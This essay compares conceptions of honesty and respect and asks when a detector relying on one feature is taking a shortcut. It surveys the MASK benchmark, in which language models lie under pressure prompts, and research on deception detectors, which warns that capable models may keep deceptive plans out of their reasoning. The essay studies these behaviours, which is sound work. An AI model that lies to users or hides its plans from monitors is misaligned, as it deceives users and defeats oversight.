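People may agree that honesty matters less when somebody is planning a surprise party and still disagree about what honesty requires. Some ask only that people say what they believe. Others want them to say what is true, to avoid misleading anyone, or to volunteer what matters to the listener. Respect has no comparable list of short definitions, although people often find it easy to recognise in a sentence. The main studies of both concepts are about measurement and contain little about shortcuts, so comparing the five views with them applies the studies to a new question.

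### Four answers about a used car

Suppose a buyer asks a car dealer's AI assistant whether a car has ever broken down. The dealer's file lists two breakdowns last year, none this year, and brakes that will soon need replacing. The assistant believes the file, but the car also had a third breakdown last year that nobody wrote down.

| Answer | Says what it believes | Says what is true | Does not try to mislead | Volunteers what matters |
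|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It hasn't broken down this year." | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "Yes, twice." | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| "Yes, three times." | No | Yes | No | No |
| "Yes, twice, and it will soon need new brakes." | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The assistant gives the first answer to make the buyer think the car has never broken down. It gives the third to sell the buyer a more expensive car, and what it meant as an exaggeration happens to be true. Each standard classifies the four answers differently.

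Most people would call "Yes, twice" an honest mistake, which suggests that saying what is true is a standard of accuracy, not honesty. The other three standards are increasingly strict. Saying the opposite of what one believes fails all three, except in jokes and fiction, and the answer that mentions the brakes passes all three. People who hold different conceptions of honesty therefore disagree mainly about misleading truths and silence.

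### Separating honesty from accuracy

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models say what they believe. It defines a lie as a statement *S* that differs from the model's belief *B* and is intended to make someone accept *S* as true. Comparing *S* with *B* therefore tests the model's honesty, while comparing *B* with the truth *T* tests the accuracy of its beliefs.

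The benchmark has 1,500 examples, each about a checkable fact, such as whether the American poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to say something false, for instance while it drafts a press statement. In most of the examples, the researchers also ask the model about the same fact three times without any pressure, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. Consistent answers count as the model's belief. Another language model extracts what each answer implies about the fact, and software compares the results. The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time.

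They tested 30 models, all now old. The table gives the results for four, in per cent. The last column is calculated from the first two and leaves out examples where the model was evasive or had no consistent belief.

| Model | Honest | Lied | Accurate | Honest, where it took a position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 82.2 | 64 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 78.6 | 33 |
| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 72.5 | 18 |
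| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 23.0 | 51 |

The benchmark's honesty score is the share of examples in which a model did not lie. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and to lie more often (a rank correlation of −0.60 with the honesty score). But a model can also score well by being ignorant or evasive. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, has the highest score, 86.9%, because it was evasive or lacked a consistent belief in 73% of the examples. The negative correlation became weaker when Ren and colleagues excluded examples without a consistent belief. It disappeared when they also gave each model ten attempts and counted a single lie as a failure.

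The benchmark treats evasion as compatible with honesty, which makes sense if honesty means saying what one believes. Someone who thinks honesty includes volunteering what matters would fault an assistant that dodged a question about a car. The benchmark also leaves out deception by omission, so answering "It hasn't broken down this year" would not count as a lie.

Ren and colleagues object that developers often present tests of factual knowledge as tests of honesty. By their definition, a model that judged honesty by checking facts would be taking a shortcut. Such a model would rate Grok 2 far above Llama 3.2 1B because Grok 2 knew more, although Grok 2 lied in 63% of the examples.

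The benchmark has remained in use. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes the same six kinds of pressure, including requests to continue a draft that contains falsehoods and requests to write disinformation. According to a paper that questions whether such tests measure deception at all, xAI uses the benchmark in its risk management framework.

### Lies and role-play

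That paper is *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, by Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind. A deception detector would warn people when an AI system is strategically deceptive, meaning it systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. To test a detector, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't have such examples, for three reasons.

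First, behaviour may cause false beliefs without any plan to do so. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may seem to have tricked its owner into thinking it needed the toilet, but it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, that suggests a habit. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably not trying to make Alice believe anything.

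Second, the model may be playing a part. In one prompt from the MASK benchmark, the model is a secret service agent, and the President asks whether some documents are still secure after a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro described its own rigid posture and steady voice, then assured the President that the documents were secure. This would count as a lie under the benchmark, but it reads like fiction. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they were likely to encounter such prompts in real use. Most of the models rated most groups of MASK prompts as much less plausible than prompts from real users. When asked who would write such a prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher. The researchers concede that the questions themselves may have made the models suspicious.

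Third, a prompt can change what a model believes. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it was very hard to get Gemini to say anything else. But after a MASK prompt, telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini. If the first prompt changed Gemini's belief, then "I am Qwen" was sincere, even though Gemini says something different in other conversations.

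Ren and colleagues have some evidence that their benchmark detects lies. They asked GPT-4o about its earlier answers in a way meant to take it out of its assigned role, and its admissions and denials matched their labels in 83.6% of cases. But an actor would also admit after the play that the lines were false, so this result fits role-play as well as lying. They also found that an instruction to be honest raised the scores of two Llama 2 models by 12.2 and 8.8 percentage points. Some of the lies may therefore have been attempts to do what the user seemed to want. They could still do harm, because a false press statement can deceive its readers whatever the model intended.

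The shortage of reliable labels makes it hard to tell whether a detector takes shortcuts. Suppose researchers label a model as deceptive only when its written reasoning contains a plan to deceive. A detector that only checks for written plans will then score perfectly but miss every model that deceives without writing its plan down. Smith and colleagues point out this problem. They accept such labels for current models but expect that more capable ones may learn to keep their plans out of their reasoning.

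They also consider looking for known falsehoods instead of deception. They would then test whether a model says what it believes, and wouldn't have to establish what it is trying to achieve. The car dealer's assistant would pass with "It hasn't broken down this year", but a follow-up question about last year would force it to admit the breakdowns, lie or refuse to answer. The test still requires knowing what the model believes, so role-play and changed beliefs remain difficulties.

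Some of these difficulties concern the model, and others concern the concept of honesty. Better experiments might show whether Gemini took the scene with the President to be real. But people could know everything about Gemini and still debate whether a false statement in a role-play is dishonest.

### Honesty on the five views

A hypothetical model labels other models' answers as honest or dishonest by relying on a single feature. The table shows whether this counts as a shortcut under each view. The written definition comes from the MASK benchmark, and the agreed core covers the three conceptions of honesty but not the standard of accuracy. "Undefined" means there is no answer until somebody picks a conception.

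| Sign of dishonesty the model uses | Disagreement leaves no shortcuts | Written definition | Annotators' judgments | Agreed core | Annotators can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer sounds hesitant | Undefined | Yes | Yes, unless they defend it | Yes | Yes |
| The answer is false | Undefined | Yes | Yes, if they excuse honest mistakes | Yes | Probably |
| The speaker believes the opposite | Undefined | No | No | No | No |
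| The answer leaves out something that matters | Undefined | Yes | Depends on the annotator | On some conceptions | Depends on why honesty matters |

Someone who insists that honesty means saying what is true could change the agreed-core column. On that conception, falsity is relevant and the speaker's belief is not, so both features would become disputed. The ordinary phrase "an honest mistake" is a good reason to resist this.

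The last row is harder to settle. Dworkin would ask what is worth caring about in honesty. If honesty matters because people depend on each other for information they can't check, then keeping quiet about the brakes is a serious failure. If it matters because a liar exploits the listener's trust, silence is less serious, at least when the buyer hasn't asked about them. A detector that relies on omissions takes a shortcut by the MASK definition, but only because Ren and colleagues chose to test explicit falsehoods.

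### Rating police officers' words

The best-known attempt to measure respect by computer used footage from police body cameras. *Language from police body camera footage shows racial disparities in officer respect* (Voigt, Camp and colleagues, 2017) studied 36,738 usable utterances by officers from 981 traffic stops in Oakland, California, during one month. The drivers stopped were 682 Black and 299 white people.

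The researchers first had 70 people rate a sample of 414 utterances, with at least ten people per utterance. Raters read what the officer said and what the driver had said just before, without learning the driver's race or gender. They rated how respectful, polite, friendly, formal and impartial the officer was, each on a four-point scale. The raters were fairly consistent, with a reliability of 0.73 to 0.91 out of a maximum of 1, depending on the scale. They rated utterances to Black drivers 0.23 points lower for respect.

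A statistical analysis reduced the five scales to two components. The first, labeled Respect, mainly combines impartiality, respectfulness, friendliness and politeness, and accounts for 71.3% of the variation. The second, Formality, accounts for 21.9%.

To score the remaining utterances, the researchers built a linear model for each component:

score = *a* + Σ *w*ₖ · *x*ₖ

Here *a* is a constant, *x*ₖ is the log-transformed count of linguistic feature *k* in the utterance, and *w*ₖ is the weight that best fits the ratings. The candidate features came largely from theories of politeness. They included apologies, thanks, the word "please", reassurances such as "no big deal", and formal titles such as "sir" and "ma'am". In the Respect model, apologies, thanks and concern for the driver's safety raised the score. Informal titles such as "my man" lowered it, and so did stumbling over words.

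The Respect model matched the raters about as well as they matched each other. Its typical error was 0.840, compared with 0.842 for an average rater measured against the other raters. But it explained only about a quarter of the variation in the ratings, so the feature counts did not capture much of what raters responded to. The Formality model did worse than an average rater, with an error of 0.882 against 0.764.

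Voigt and colleagues applied the models to every utterance and found that officers spoke less respectfully to Black drivers than to white drivers, even after controlling for the driver's age and gender, the officer's race, searches and the outcome of the stop. White drivers were 57% more likely to hear an utterance from the most respectful tenth, and Black drivers were 61% more likely to hear one from the least respectful tenth. The gap was already present in the first 5% of a stop, when the driver had said little, and it was not due to a few extreme officers. They do not claim to know what causes the gap.

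Officers were about equally formal with both groups, so a model that used formality as a shortcut for respect would have missed the disparity.

The Respect model relies on at least one feature that looks like a shortcut, which is stumbling over words. Stumbling is not disrespectful on any familiar conception of respect, and an officer with a stutter would lose points for it. Voigt and colleagues included the feature because they expected it to capture an officer's anxiety, and they report that their results hold without it. The finding about race also doesn't depend on the model alone, since the human raters found a similar difference in the sample.

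### Signs and parts of respect

Using a formal title could be part of what respect consists of, or it could be only a sign that tends to accompany respect. Relying on a sign is not always a shortcut, since a detector that reads transcripts has only words as evidence, and people also infer attitudes from words. It becomes a shortcut when the model keeps relying on the sign in cases where it no longer accompanies respect.

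Testers can check this with minimal pairs. An officer might say "Could you step out of the car, sir?" to one driver and "You're a real genius, sir" to another. A model that counts titles adds the same amount to both scores for "sir". *T-FIX* (2025) reports a similar fault in a language model's explanations of its politeness judgments. Experts generally agreed with the explanations about plain cues such as "thank you". But the explanations also treated "we" as conveying solidarity in a case where it referred to an institution, and the experts only partly accepted this.

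Golazizian, Rahmati and colleagues (2026, *The Subjectivity of Respect in Police Traffic Stops*) wrote a detailed rubric for respect from research, police training materials and fieldwork in Los Angeles. They use it to compare people's explanations of their ratings with a model's, but it could also serve as a written definition. Drivers get credit for saying "sir" or "ma'am" only if they use the title genuinely, so the rubric treats the title as a sign of an attitude. The rubric for officers lists greetings, introductions and professional language, but not titles. Apologies count in favour of both officers and drivers.

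Whether an apology is part of respect depends on whether respect is an attitude or a way of treating people. *Sorry, Not Sorry*, a study of how people behave when they apologise, distinguishes sincere apologies, which involve guilt and accepting responsibility, from instrumental ones, which people make to avoid punishment or rejection. Some officers may say "sorry for the delay" at every stop because their training requires it. Those words are a poor sign of respect if respect is an attitude, but if it is a way of treating people, they can be part of it whatever the officer feels, since the driver still hears the officer acknowledge the inconvenience. A transcript can show that an officer apologised, but often not whether the apology was sincere.

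In one entry of the drivers' rubric, a driver who openly admits to being on probation shows respect by being forthcoming. This resembles the strictest conception of honesty, which requires people to volunteer what matters. Someone who thinks drivers don't owe officers this information would not call a silent driver dishonest or disrespectful.

### Differences between raters

The Oakland raters had an average age of 25, and the researchers averaged their scores. Golazizian and colleagues, by contrast, compared 27 annotators with different experiences of the police, who rated officers and drivers on a five-point scale. Annotators who had worked in law enforcement rated officers 0.53 points higher and drivers 0.84 points higher than annotators with no such background and no history of arrest. Surprisingly, annotators who had been arrested or incarcerated also rated officers higher, by 0.55 points,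 but there were only two of them. The annotators' race, gender and age made no significant difference.

The same analysis found that officers whom annotators perceived as having a foreign accent received ratings 1.36 points lower. Some of those officers may have behaved differently, but the accent itself may have influenced the ratings. If it did, a model that learned to give lower ratings for accents would predict the annotators' ratings well. It would still be taking a shortcut by the annotators' own standard if, when asked, they rejected accent as a reason for a lower rating.

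*Community-Informed AI Models for Police Accountability* (Graham, Alcocer and colleagues, 2024) reports more agreement. In a large survey for the same project, Los Angeles residents of all racial groups described respect in similar terms, such as professionalism, transparency and kindness. In interviews, however, drivers differed about why respect matters. Black and Latine drivers took it as a sign that a stop would probably be lawful and peaceful. White drivers more often valued it because it made the stop more pleasant.

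People who agree on a word like "professionalism" can still disagree about particular cases. Golazizian and colleagues found in their fieldwork that people often had conflicting preferences about the same behaviour. The reasons people give may explain some of this. A driver who wants reassurance that a traffic stop will be peaceful might care more about a calm explanation than about being called "sir", while a driver who wants courtesy might care about both.

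### Differences between cultures

Research on politeness across cultures covers many of the same cues, although politeness is not quite respect, since people can be politely contemptuous. According to *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (2026), British speakers say "please" routinely, while Americans often avoid it, particularly when one person has power over the other. The paper also cites a study of emails to university staff in which British students marked the difference in power through deference, while Australian students treated their lecturers as social peers. A model that learned respect from the British emails might mark down the Australian ones for lacking deference, even though their writers were following a different convention for the same relationship.

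*The FIX Benchmark* (2024) describes politeness in Japan as often involving acknowledging other people's place, and politeness in Spanish-speaking countries as focusing on mutual respect. Where respect includes acknowledging someone's place, using the right title is almost part of respect. This resembles conception B, which treats a breach of rank as disrespectful in itself.

People sometimes apologize without admitting fault. *Politeness when native Japanese speakers and Uzbek Japanese learners give warnings* found that speakers almost always apologized before warning somebody that an act was prohibited, such as eating where food was not allowed. The speakers had done nothing wrong, so the apology served to soften the warning. A model that treated every "sorry" as an admission of fault would misread these warnings.

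*Thoughts and Behaviors of Chinese and Japanese Doctors* cites research on how the two cultures view apologies. In Japan, someone who offers compensation without apologising seems insincere. In China, where compensation matters more, a verbal apology alone may not count as an apology. After a serious mistake, a doctor's verbal apology could therefore be an essential part of respect in a Japanese hospital but inadequate in a Chinese one.

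These differences have limits. For *TyDIP*, Srinivasan and Choi (2022) collected politeness ratings for 500 requests in each of nine languages, including Hindi, Korean and Hungarian. A multilingual model trained to judge politeness only on English examples told the most polite quarter of requests from the least polite quarter with 81% accuracy on average, but only 67% in Russian. Guessing would give 50%. Most of the English cues that the researchers translated had a similar relation to politeness in the other languages. They also found that formality cannot be used as a substitute for politeness, although their classifier rated the formal version of a sentence as more polite than an informal version with the same meaning.

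*Studying Politeness across Cultures using English Twitter and Mandarin Weibo* (Li, Hickman and colleagues, 2020) compared 5,300 American posts with 5,300 Chinese ones. In the Chinese posts, thanks were more strongly associated with politeness, and informal language was more strongly associated with rudeness. A word list would probably misjudge one of the paper's examples, a generous Mandarin invitation that can translate literally as a threat to get angry unless the guest comes to dinner.

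### Respect on the five views

The next table applies the five views to a model that uses a single feature to judge how respectful an officer is. The written definition is the Los Angeles rubric for officers.

| Feature the model uses | Disagreement leaves no shortcuts | Written definition | Annotators' judgments | Agreed core | Annotators can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stumbling over words | Undefined | Yes | Yes, unless they defend it | Yes | Yes |
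| Formal title | Undefined | Yes | Depends on the annotator | On some conceptions | Yes, if titles only accompany respect |
| Apology | Undefined | No | Depends on the annotator | On some conceptions | Depends on whether respect is an attitude |
| Mockery | Undefined | No | No | No | No |

Whether relying on a title such as "sir" is a shortcut depends on the details of the document. Under the rubric for drivers, a genuine "sir" is a relevant feature, so relying on it would not be a shortcut.

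All the views except the sceptic's agree about hesitant answers and stumbling officers, as long as annotators would not defend hesitation or stumbling as reasons. They also agree that a speaker's belief that their own statement is false is relevant to honesty, and that mockery is relevant to respect. They disagree about omissions, titles and apologies.

Because conceptions of honesty have short definitions, they are easier to test separately than conceptions of respect. Ren and colleagues, for example, test honesty and accuracy separately and report the results side by side. A developer who wants a model to volunteer information can see that the MASK benchmark does not test for this. By contrast, someone who relies on a respect score has to find out who the raters were, who was speaking to whom, and in which country.

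A reader who sees only a model's honesty score may not know which conception of honesty it reflects. Vulpe, Rughiniș and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI through character*, studied how the AI company Anthropic writes about its models. They use "moral compression" to mean turning disagreements about words like "honest" and "respectful" into a portable principle, label or score. If evasive answers raise a model's honesty score, for example, the score reflects a conception on which silence is not dishonest.

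Honesty is harder to label than respect. Whether a model lied depends on what it believed and intended, and Smith and colleagues show how uncertain both can be. Respect also involves attitudes, and a transcript leaves out the tone of voice that might reveal sarcasm. But the Oakland raters needed only a sentence or two to rate respect fairly consistently, without agreeing on a definition of it.
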